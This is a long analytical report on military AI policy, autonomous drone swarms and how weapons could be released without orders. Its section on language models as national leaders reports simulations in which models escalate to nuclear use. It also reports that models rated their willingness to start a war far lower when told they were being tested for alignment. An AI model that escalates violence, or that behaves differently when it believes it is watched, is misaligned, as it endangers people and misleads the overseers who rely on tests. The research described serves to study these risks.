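In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on how ten military AI projects followed a separate set of Pentagon guidelines on responsible AI. Some of the projects identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials from four projects said their requirements did not align with the guidelines, and officials from three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office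 that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage, but the findings suggest that the Pentagon may lack the staff to apply even its existing rules.

The directive's limits on time and area depend on what the commander intended. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field a weapon with no such limits, but the directive sets no maximum. Its wording would allow a two-day search across a whole province if the commander intended one and the other requirements were met. The directive does not cover sea mines, which can wait for years.

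The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if they lost communications, they could not select and attack targets that an authorised person had not already chosen. The 2023 version has no equivalent clause. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of "failure", and requires designers to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failure to an acceptable level.

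Under the directive's current text, a drone that loses its link may finish an attack on a target that an operator has selected. If its designers intend it to look for a new target instead, it has an autonomous mode and needs senior approval, unless another exemption applies. Once approved, it may keep looking for a target without a link as long as it stays within the intended time and area. The directive therefore does not prohibit the kind of drone that Russia launched at Zaporizhzhia, although the reviewers would have to consider the risk to people nearby and whether the weapon is lawful.

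### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, but did not publish, a new version of the military's targeting doctrine, which describes how American forces decide what to attack. According to Bloomberg reporters who saw the document, a new chapter on the future foresees a shift from people initiating actions to AI initiating them while people monitor. The chapter also says the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV.

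This is a forecast about how forces will approve attacks, which the directive hardly regulates. The forecast does not give permission to use a particular weapon. If AI initiates an attack and a person only monitors it, the attack goes ahead unless that person objects, which is little protection when one operator supervises many drones.

The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. It also adds material on reducing harm to civilians. In response to the Bloomberg report, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That statement describes current practice, so it does not contradict a chapter about the future.

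### The order for a new directive

On 5 June, Trump signed the memorandum that ordered the update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year because AI is changing quickly. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology could be out of date within six months.

The memorandum could lead to either looser or stricter rules. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean fewer reviews. It also requires all the AI they adopt to be controllable, which it defines as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to take corrective action as needed. If the Pentagon applied that definition strictly to weapons, it could not field a drone without a radio link, because nobody could monitor or correct it in flight.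 The words "as needed" probably allow a looser reading.

The 2023 directive excludes systems that are not weapons. The command software that CSIS wants the new directive to cover could therefore go unreviewed, even if it made the most important decision.

The public may not see all of the new rules, because the memorandum calls for a classified annex. Congress should know more, since the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.

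### What Congress has asked for

On 12 June, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, sent Hegseth six questions about the update (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians, and whether the group that buys most of its drones had any staff assigned to civilian harm. He was also concerned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, and that the country might then close its bases to American forces.

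Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, is less worried about it. Horowitz trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, because commanders have little use for unreliable ones, but also thinks Congress should codify the human role in decisions about the use of force.

The Senate Armed Services Committee had already approved a draft that would do some of this. Liang reports that it would turn the directive's review process into law and require weapons to allow:

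- supervision by a human operator;
- a way to intervene or end an attack;
- a fail-safe that enables manual control;
- records of how the weapon selected its targets.

Read strictly, the first three would rule out any drone that has to work without a link. The committee may not have meant this, because Liang describes the draft as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons. Investigators could use the required records to settle the sort of question that those in Zaporizhzhia struggled with, if the records survived the explosion or the drone transmitted them first.

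The draft would also create a database of failures and near misses, and prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. That prohibition would be stronger than the 2022 US pledge, which is only a political commitment.

The House version has less detail about weapons but covers more of the planning process. It would require guidelines for AI that recommends targets or "materially influence[s]" decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, called this a "big change" and noted that the Pentagon had used a lot of such software to plan strikes on Iran. Normally, many planners with different expertise check one another's work. If one program does most of that work, they may know little about how it reached its conclusions.

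The defence bill still appeared to be pending in early December, so none of these proposals was yet binding.

### The British debate

British policy is about as open to interpretation as the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI requires human involvement that suits the context in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. A person could provide it by supervising the weapon in real time, or only by setting its limits beforehand.

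A House of Lords committee examined the policy in 2023 and thought it too vague. It urged the government to define autonomous weapons and to ensure human control at every stage of a weapon's life. The government declined to adopt a narrow definition because it could soon be out of date.

The British government, unlike the American one, has said that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, but without an agreed definition it is hard to say what this rules out. American officials have kept the option open, saying that the United States might be compelled to develop such weapons if its competitors did. However, the American directive defines the weapons it covers and names the officials who must approve them, so legislators can at least ask those officials what they approved.

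### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, tried to set a limit of its own by contract. It had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on a court opinion to describe what followed:

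1. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
2. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept such a term by 27 February.
3. Anthropic refused on 26 February.
4. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant "supply chain risk", a finding that allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier's products.
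5. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The dispute concerned Claude, which can analyse large amounts of data and suggest targets, rather than software inside a small drone. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran. Anthropic objected to removing people from the decision to attack, but not to every military use.

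It argued that current AI models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon argued that a commander must be able to count on software to perform any lawful task. According to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments and classified documents. NSPM-11 later made the Pentagon's position general policy by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system on which American forces depend. CSIS makes the related argument that the military should own its command software, because something so important should not be exposed to decisions by a company's chief executive.

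The Pentagon's case is strong for software that a unit relies on in the middle of an operation. It is weaker against a restriction that Anthropic had stated openly in advance, because the Pentagon could have used another model for autonomous weapons and kept Claude for other work. Anthropic's case also has a gap, because if its models are too unreliable to choose targets, the directive's tests and reviews should keep them out of autonomous weapons anyway. But that safeguard depends on officials applying the rules strictly, which a supplier cannot check when the Pentagon will not discuss individual reviews.

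Two courts have ruled on the government's designations of Anthropic, under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, under a law that focuses on adversaries who might sabotage a system. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, under a law that covers disruption or manipulation by "any person". The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the question turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" by a supplier is not a supply chain risk under the law, in a passage quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation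 of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and forbid contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude. Lin's decision remained in effect after the ruling, and Anthropic said it was considering whether to seek further review. Neither court had to decide whether AI should choose targets.

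OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon just after Anthropic refused. By OpenAI's account, the contract permits all lawful uses but bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The company also said that its models would run only in the cloud, not on the weapons, and that the contract holds the Pentagon to the policies in force at signing, even if it later loosens them. Those policies include the 2023 directive, which requires human judgment but not human control of each attack, so a limit that depends on it may exclude very little.

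## China's drone swarms and what is known of its stocks

Congress debates American drone purchases in public, but outsiders have to infer what China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) is buying, mostly from state television, arms fairs, tenders and foreign intelligence. These sources contain a good deal of information about what China has built and tested, but very little about what it has in storage.

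### Weapons in service, on test and on display

The table grades the evidence for several Chinese weapons and production figures. It draws on the US Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), Hindustan Times' *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes* (a reprinted Wall Street Journal investigation), Defence Blog's *China places massive order for kamikaze drones*, Army Recognition's *China's new Atlas drone swarm system demonstrates how algorithm-driven warfare becomes operational*, and SourceHere's *IDEX 2025* (2025).

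| Weapon or figure | Evidence | Grade | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing Loong and Caihong strike drones | Supplied to ten countries, including Pakistan and Egypt | In service | Department of War |
| Small first-person-view attack drones | Footage and reports of PLA training | Probably in service | Defence Blog |
| Atlas swarm system | Strike at a test range, March 2026 | Tested | Army Recognition |
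| Jiutian, a large drone meant to release smaller ones | First flight, December 2025 | Tested in flight | Hindustan Times |
| Armed "robot wolves" | Military parade, September 2025 | Advertised | Hindustan Times |
| ASN-301, a radar-hunting drone resembling the Harpy | Arms fair, 2025 | Advertised | SourceHere |
| Capacity to make a million or more cheap drones a year | Press estimate | Inferred | Hindustan Times |
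| Order for almost a million one-way attack drones | One unnamed company representative | Inferred | Defence Blog |

None of these figures gives the size of China's stockpile, and reliable estimates are hard to find. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) describes many Chinese drones but does not say how many small attack drones the PLA holds.

The reported order for a million drones is the closest available figure for China's stocks. A representative of Poly Technologies, a Chinese arms company, told Defence Blog that the government wanted the drones by 2026 and that the company was turning away other customers. The representative had reason to exaggerate demand and did not say what type of drone was ordered. The quantity is plausible because Chinese factories could make about that many in a year. Ukrainian crews reported about 14,000 strike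 missions a day in 2026. At that rate, with one drone per mission, a million drones would last only about ten weeks.

Tenders and patents are weaker evidence. In one 2024 tender, the PLA sought a mobile unit with reconnaissance drones, robot dogs, a system for projecting deepfake videos onto buildings and a sound weapon loud enough to nearly rupture eardrums. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the Wall Street Journal that it read like a "fever dream" and that a tender does not prove the PLA ever acquires the system. According to UNIAN, Chinese defence companies and military-linked institutions have published at least 930 patent applications on swarms since 2022, compared with about 60 in the United States. Many of the Chinese applications describe small changes to algorithms. In one simulation, five defending drones modelled on hawks destroyed five attackers modelled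 on doves in 5.3 seconds, but this is little guide to how real drones would cope with jamming.

Counting only military drones would also miss a large reserve of civilian ones. Gertz's commentary *China shifting military forces to advanced drone warfare(Ⅱ)* discusses the PLA's plans to mobilise the commercial drone industry. The plans assume that civilian drones need "only minor modifications" for battle, and would place manufacturers' technicians in combat units. China makes most of the world's small civilian drones, so its supply of convertible aircraft is far larger than the stock in PLA depots.

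China's leaders may not have an accurate count either. According to the US Department of War, He Weidong, then one of the PLA's most senior generals, complained in March 2024 of poor equipment and of false reports to the military leadership. He was reportedly detained a year later during a corruption purge.

### How the Atlas swarm works

Atlas is the best-documented Chinese swarm system. Its maker is the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC). EurAsian Times (2026) lists its parts as a launch vehicle called Swarm-2, which carries 48 fixed-wing drones, a command vehicle that can control 96 drones at once, and a support vehicle. State media showed a full attack on 25 March 2026. That demonstration and descriptions of the system suggest the following sequence:

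1. Reconnaissance finds several vehicles that look alike, and the system identifies one as the command vehicle.
2. The launcher opens and releases the drones. Defaiya's *China Unveils 96-Unit Autonomous Kill Chain Drone Swarm with 3-Second Launch Speed* (2026) implies a gap of three seconds between drones, so a full load would take less than two and a half minutes.
3. The drones exchange positions and sensor readings by radio, and software combines their views to locate targets.
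4. Software divides the work. Some drones carry cameras, some carry warheads and others relay signals.
5. If the situation changes or the swarm loses drones, the remaining ones can take on new tasks.
6. A drone locks on to the target in flight and attacks.

One operator can manage the whole swarm, grouping drones and changing their tasks. The footage does not show whether a person or the software chose the vehicle in the first step, so it is unclear whether the drones were semi-autonomous or autonomous. Either way, one operator would have little time to check each target in a large attack.

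The third step is probably the weakest. Justin Bradley, an aerospace engineer at North Carolina State University, told the Wall Street Journal that drones cannot yet see well enough to know where the others are. They depend on radio messages, which an enemy can jam. CETC says that its swarms can recover from jamming and lost communications. But it admits, in an article summarised in Global Times' *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, that they still have trouble with small targets in cluttered surroundings and with coordinating drones in the air, on land and at sea. These admissions are more informative than the company's praise for its swarms, because a manufacturer has little reason to invent weaknesses.

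China's National University of Defence Technology has tested a different way of dealing with jamming. State television showed one operator monitoring a swarm of more than 200 drones, each with software that "negotiates" tasks with the others. Il Giornale's *200 droni, 1 soldato* reports that if jamming cuts their communications, the drones can switch to an autonomous mode, keep searching for targets and guide loitering munitions. If this is accurate, the operator could not call off an attack while the swarm was in autonomous mode.

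The Department of War was more sceptical, judging that, as of 2024, Chinese military drones advertised as having AI generally still needed people to program fixed targets, fly them remotely or give extensive inputs. It called the advertised AI features modest or aspirational. Both televised tests came later, so this judgement may be out of date, but a successful demonstration at a test range does not refute it.

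It is also unclear how many Atlas systems the PLA has. Launching 1,000 drones at once would take 21 launch vehicles and 11 command vehicles. Other countries could look for these trucks by satellite, which makes Atlas easier to count than quadcopters stored in boxes. Il Giornale gives Swarm-2's drones a range of about 150 kilometres, enough to cross the Taiwan Strait at its narrowest point.

### A definition that almost no weapon meets

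In April 2018 China told the Geneva talks that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A state could therefore have built up a stockpile without breaking such a ban. A Chinese position paper that month listed five basic features of these weapons.

| Feature | Meaning | Weapons that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Jammers, reconnaissance drones |
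| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Drones with terminal guidance |
| No termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | Patriot, Harop and anything else with a working abort control |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and maims regardless of conditions or targets | Harpy, CAPTOR and other weapons with narrow target profiles |
| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and gains abilities beyond human expectations | Apparently every weapon now in service |

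The definition is usually read as covering only weapons that have all five features. The paper said the list was not exhaustive, but adding required features would only narrow the definition.

An old contact mine meets every part of the definition except learning. It kills, needs nobody after the crew lays it, cannot be called off and sinks whatever strikes it. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia would fall further outside the definition, because its developers had trained it to recognise particular objects. Chinese swarms also fall outside it, since CETC describes fully autonomous learning during operations as a goal it has yet to reach.

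A narrow definition avoids banning missile defences that many states rely on, and more governments might accept it. But China would give up almost nothing by accepting a ban this narrow, because the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks and few commanders would want a weapon that they could not stop and that attacked regardless of the target.

China's later statements have added to the definition without widening it. In a 2021 paper, China urged major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and warned of miscalculation and escalation. In 2022 it proposed dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which have all five features, and "acceptable" ones, which remain under human control and can be suspended at any time. Many weapons fit neither category. A swarm that keeps hunting after jamming cuts its link would not be "acceptable", because people could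 not suspend it while the link was down, but it would be "unacceptable" only if it was also indiscriminate and capable of learning.

In autumn 2026, 163 states at the UN General Assembly backed a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. TV3 reports that China was among nine states that abstained, while the United States and Russia were among five that voted against. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, describes China's policy as carefully maintained ambiguity. Abstaining suits that policy because it lets China avoid openly opposing a popular resolution without committing to a treaty that might cover its swarms.

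### Chinese military writing on human control and escalation

Some Chinese officers have long expected people to lose control of the pace of battle. In 2016 Chen Hanghui, of a PLA command college, described a "singularity" at which the human mind could no longer keep up and armies would have to hand decisions to machines. A group of Chinese military theorists wrote in October 2024 that future war would be "driven by algorithms", with swarms as the main way of fighting.

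Sunny Cheung, of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, sees a growing consensus in Chinese military writing that autonomous systems could outperform people on particular tactical missions. The PLA has an unusual reason to find this attractive, because it has not fought a war since 1979 and its leaders worry about the competence of both soldiers and commanders.

The Communist Party's control over the military works against letting weapons act without human approval. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, argue that drone warfare moves too fast for China's chain of command. They cite Delta, the software through which Ukrainian units share a live picture of the battlefield. American analysts doubt that the party will let officers decide for themselves. One of them, Joshua Arostegui,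 told Gertz that political oversight and ethical reviews could slow PLA units so much that American forces would have a decisive advantage in speed.

Tight party control could make an unauthorised release less likely, but the leadership could insist on ordering every launch itself and still let software choose the targets. It might even prefer software that follows rules set in Beijing to an officer who uses their own judgment.

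Chinese views on escalation are harder to establish. Gregory Allen, an American analyst who met Chinese officials and scholars in 2018, reported that several of them feared that military AI would make misperception and unintended escalation more likely, because states had not agreed on norms for its use. The mobilisation plans that Gertz describes reflect a more specific fear that adversaries will use drones to kill senior generals and scientists or sabotage sensitive sites. Commanders who expect this might treat a stray drone near a headquarters as the start of an attack.

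### Does uncertainty drive the purchases?

Suppose an American planner wants one interceptor for each Chinese attack drone and thinks that China has between 100,000 and a million of them. The planner leans towards buying a million interceptors, because losing a war would be worse than wasting money. Chinese planners see the order and conclude that they need more drones to get through. Uncertainty about software adds to the pressure, because each side has to assume that the other's piloted drones could find and attack targets without pilots by the time a war began.

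This is plausible, but the record only partly supports it. The United States and China did copy each other's early experiments. In 2015 one pilot controlled 50 drones at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, and a Chinese state company broke that record the next year. The same thing happened in 2017. But these were public demonstrations, so each side was responding to something it had seen, and neither was buying a stockpile.

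The main arguments for the larger American purchases also rested on what was visible rather than on doubt about China's stocks. Officials justified Replicator in 2023 by pointing to China's ships, missiles and troops, and a Pentagon memo of July 2025 cited the millions of cheap drones that adversaries produce each year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (August 2026) called for mass production of cheap precision weapons because the United States had depleted its own arsenal.

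In December 2025 the Department of War published its view that the AI in China's advertised drones was modest or aspirational. If fear of unknown Chinese software were driving American spending, this assessment should have weakened the case for it, but the department requested $54.6 billion for uncrewed systems the following year. This is an imperfect test of the motive, because officials may have had more worrying secret intelligence, and they may have wanted the drones to attack Chinese ships whatever software China had.

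China's motives are harder to trace. The war in Ukraine explains Swarm-2 and the reported order for almost a million drones at least as well as Replicator does. Chinese state television devoted half an hour to Replicator in 2024, and CETC displayed Swarm-2 that November, but engineers had probably started work on Swarm-2 before Replicator began. The starting date of the drone order is unknown. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war’s latest drone tactics?* (2026) calls China's study of the war the most systematic by any outside power, and the Pentagon has also drawn on it for its own programmes.

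Uncertainty about the other side's stock probably matters more when a government considers buying fewer drones. China or the United States could announce that it had cut its orders or removed autonomous modes from its software, but the other would have no good way to check. Even a verified cut in the PLA's stock might not persuade American planners to reduce their own, because Chinese factories could restart production quickly.

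## How weapons could be released that no one ordered

Neither China nor the United States can check how the other's drones are programmed to behave in a crisis. If both kept large numbers of drones ready to launch, a mistake on one side could start an attack that neither government had chosen. Nobody has publicly documented an unordered release on that scale, so the evidence comes from small accidents, comparisons with other automated systems, and simulations.

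Weapons could go into action without a valid order in four main ways. Automated forces on two sides could provoke each other, a fault could affect many weapons at once, an enemy could break into the command system, or a small group or an AI system could take control. Each requires several things to go wrong together, so it can be no more likely than the least likely of them.

### Flash wars and the flash crash

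A "flash war" is fighting that starts or spreads because automated forces react to each other faster than people can intervene. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. American regulators later reconstructed what happened:

1. One firm's program began selling about $4.1 billion of contracts tied to a share index. It set its pace by how much others were trading and ignored the price.
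2. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another within seconds.
3. This raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster.
4. Other programs detected abnormal prices and stopped trading, which left few buyers.
5. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

No program had to malfunction for this to happen. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that a flash war could develop even faster, because trading programs work under structured constraints while military systems face opponents on an unpredictable battlefield. The market also had protections that armies lack. The exchange could pause every trader at once, and officials later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Harvard's Belfer Center describes automated warning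 systems that can pause an engagement when they detect signs of risk, but a pause by only one side is dangerous if the other really is attacking.

In another way, the comparison with financial trading exaggerates the danger. A trade takes a fraction of a second, but a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs six minutes to cover 10 kilometres. The comparison fits jamming, cyberattacks and missile defence better than it fits drones.

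A flash war could start only if both sides had forces that react without approval and one side's forces mistook something minor for an attack. Their reaction would then have to trigger the other side's forces, and the fighting would have to escalate faster than commanders could stop it. The least plausible step is one side's automatic reaction triggering the other's. Most automatic weapons in service are defensive and fire only at something approaching, so two air-defence batteries facing each other across a border would not set each other off. A flash war becomes much more plausible if a government lets software order counterattacks.

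Some existing weapons could trigger each other locally. If an air-defence crew detects a Harpy drone and switches on a radar to shoot it down, the radar emits the signal that the Harpy homes in on. But this exchange can start only after someone has launched the Harpy, and it ends when the drone or the radar is destroyed.

Experts disagree about how much this matters. CNAS (2021) warns that people could lose control of escalation and find it much harder to end a war, even one they started deliberately. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype in claims that military AI will transform deterrence. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that stability for nuclear states will depend fundamentally on "second-strike" forces, which can retaliate after absorbing an attack. As Perimeter's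 defenders also argued, a government that is sure it can retaliate does not have to act immediately.

### RAND's war game

In 2020 RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which reports on a war game set in a future East Asia where China, the United States and American allies had large numbers of AI and autonomous systems. The Chinese side left many decisions to machines but had many people on its ships and submarines. The United States and Japan did the reverse, with people making most decisions and machines doing much of the fighting. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, in Japan, describes the main moves:

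1. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system, with little effect.
2. American and Japanese warships held an exercise with their missile defences in fully autonomous mode. China only watched.
3. China's AI directed a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
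4. China began unrestricted submarine operations, in which an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship was sunk.
5. The United States and Japan sent anti-submarine forces, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft.
6. The allies sank a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths.
7. China launched a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties.

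RAND concluded from the war game that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In the foundation's account, misunderstanding mattered at least as much. The Americans could not interpret a blockade designed by an AI, and China may have thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk. None of these moves was clearly an attack that nobody wanted, so the game is better evidence that governments could misread each other's machines than that weapons could release themselves. It was also a single game, and different players might have stopped after the failed blockade.

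RAND judged escalation less likely when people make the decisions and machines are the ones exposed to attack, because losing a machine creates less pressure to retaliate. But this arrangement left the United States and Japan reacting to China's moves, so a military that cares most about keeping the initiative has a reason to choose a more dangerous one.

### Language models as national leaders

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human players with language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. Each simulation had eight invented nations, all run by the same model. Over 14 simulated days, the nations chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack, and a separate model summarised the consequences. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios (a neutral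 start, an invasion and a cyberattack), for a total of 150 simulations.

The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at the start, and none later de-escalated by a statistically significant amount. In some runs the average score jumped by more than 50% in a single day, with no pattern that the researchers could predict.

In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 did so in 0.21% of its actions. Because eight nations take hundreds of actions in two weeks, this came to an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, averaged about 20. It once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for a nuclear attack.

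Those models are now old, but newer ones have also used nuclear weapons in simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. Each model used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, because the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more severe one. In both cases GPT-5.2 had already chosen an extreme step, a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. An accidental release is probably most dangerous after such a step, when the opponent already expects the worst and cannot tell that it was an accident.

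A much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found less nuclear use. It collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers on nuclear policy from eight models. In crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers, but a strike in less than 2%. The format may explain the difference from Payne's results, since Payne's models had to win a long contest while these answered one question at a time. The models were also inconsistent: when asked the same crisis question five times, they gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions.

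### What makes the models escalate less

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated Rivera's neutral scenario with one small model and tried some simple changes. Lowering the "temperature", a setting for how random a model's output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%, from 6.37 to 3.33. Instructing the model to think through de-escalation strategies before acting cut the score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear actions. The paper concludes that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. That conclusion rests on only ten runs of each version of one model, though the effects were large.

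In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran 320 games in which models repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing. War broke out in 65% of the basic two-player games, but in only 42.5% when the players could send each other messages. It broke out in 81.3% of three-player games, and in every game where the players knew which round would be the last.

An explicit goal or a deadline can make an AI model more likely to use nuclear weapons. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) found that AI players kept avoiding war until one side was given an explicit objective to settle a border dispute on its own terms. That side then used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say that their free-form moves may also explain why their results differed from Payne's. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons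 in 17% of games without a deadline and in all games with one. Real war plans normally include objectives and often deadlines, so a model that is restrained in a neutral test may not be restrained in use.

The language of the question can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only one of two countries has nuclear weapons and the model decides its final move. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

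Models also behave differently when told they are being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" reduced the average score from 20.7 to 7.3. A safety test that is obviously a test could therefore make a model look much more peaceful than it would be in a command post.

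These simulations can show that a behaviour is possible and, if researchers change one thing at a time, what makes it more or less common. They cannot show how likely a real war is because, as an essay in War on the Rocks points out, there have been no nuclear wars between states to compare them with. They also show less about unordered release than they may seem to, because the researchers gave the models authority to act, which a government could withhold. But Rivera and colleagues warn that officials who come to rely on a model's advice may carry it out with little thought, which would leave the model effectively in charge.

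### One fault in many weapons

A software fault can do the same damage without an enemy or a crisis. Suppose, with invented figures, that an army launches 10,000 autonomous drones a day. Each drone encounters 20 objects that are not targets, such as buses and tractors, and the software wrongly matches one in 10,000 of these objects to its target profile. The drones would then make an expected 20 wrong attacks a day (10,000 × 20 ÷ 10,000).

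If each error has its own cause, the daily number of errors will be close to 20 on most days. But the same average could come from 499 days with no errors and one day with 10,000, when every drone attacks the wrong thing. A faulty update might cause this, or the first snowfall of the year if the developers trained the software only on summer images.

| Invented example | Separate errors | One shared fault |
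|---|---|---|
| Average wrong attacks per day | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong attacks on a typical day | about 20 | 0 |
| Worst day in 500 | about 35 | 10,000 |
| Chance that a 100-day trial shows no errors | almost zero | 82% |

An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how bad the worst day could be. Testing is also least likely to find the more dangerous pattern, because a longer trial helps only if it includes the conditions that set off the fault. League and Dawson similarly argue that running the same language model a thousand times measures its habits precisely but does not reveal a bias that every run shares.

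Suppose 200,000 drones sit in launchers, each with a one-in-a-million chance per day of launching by mistake. If the faults are independent, one drone launches about every five days, and engineers soon start looking for the cause. If a single command program controls all the launchers and has the same daily chance of failing, it runs for about 2,700 years on average before it fails and launches all 200,000 at once. No test could confirm that a failure is so rare, so the owner would have to rely on the design.

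A shared fault could release a stockpile only if many launchers depended on the same software, their weapons were ready, and the fault caused a launch. The third condition is the least likely to be met, because most faults stop a machine. The American drone boats that failed together in a 2025 exercise, for example, shut down. Designers can make a shutdown more likely by having the software halt whenever data is missing or contradictory. But that helps little if the software launches on its own sensor readings, because a false reading can look complete and consistent, as a Patriot crew found in 2003.

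Using different software in different weapons limits the damage from a software failure. Suppose the army splits its 10,000 drones equally between two independent programs, each of which fails completely on one day in 500. There are still 20 wrong attacks a day on average, but a day when one program fails has 5,000 instead of 10,000, and both fail together only once in 250,000 days. This works only if the programs are independent. Weapons from two manufacturers could make the same mistake on the same day if both companies use the same free object-detection program or train on the same photographs. Installing each update on a small part of the fleet first would also help, and would be cheaper than maintaining two programs.

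### An enemy in the command system

An intruder who wanted to release another country's weapons would have to reach the command system and issue an order that the weapons accepted as genuine. The weapons would also have to be ready, and the release would have to go unnoticed until it was too late to stop. The most doubtful of these conditions is that the weapons would accept the order. Breaking into a network does not by itself provide the secret codes that prove an order is genuine, if the owner keeps them elsewhere. Requiring codes from two people in different places makes forgery harder still. These protections are much weaker against an insider, or against someone who tampers with the software before the weapons reach the army.

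This route is also less likely because an enemy with access to a stockpile would usually gain more by disabling the weapons than by launching them and risking hits on its own forces. The exceptions are a third party that wants to start a war between two others, and an enemy that could turn the weapons on their owner or the owner's allies.

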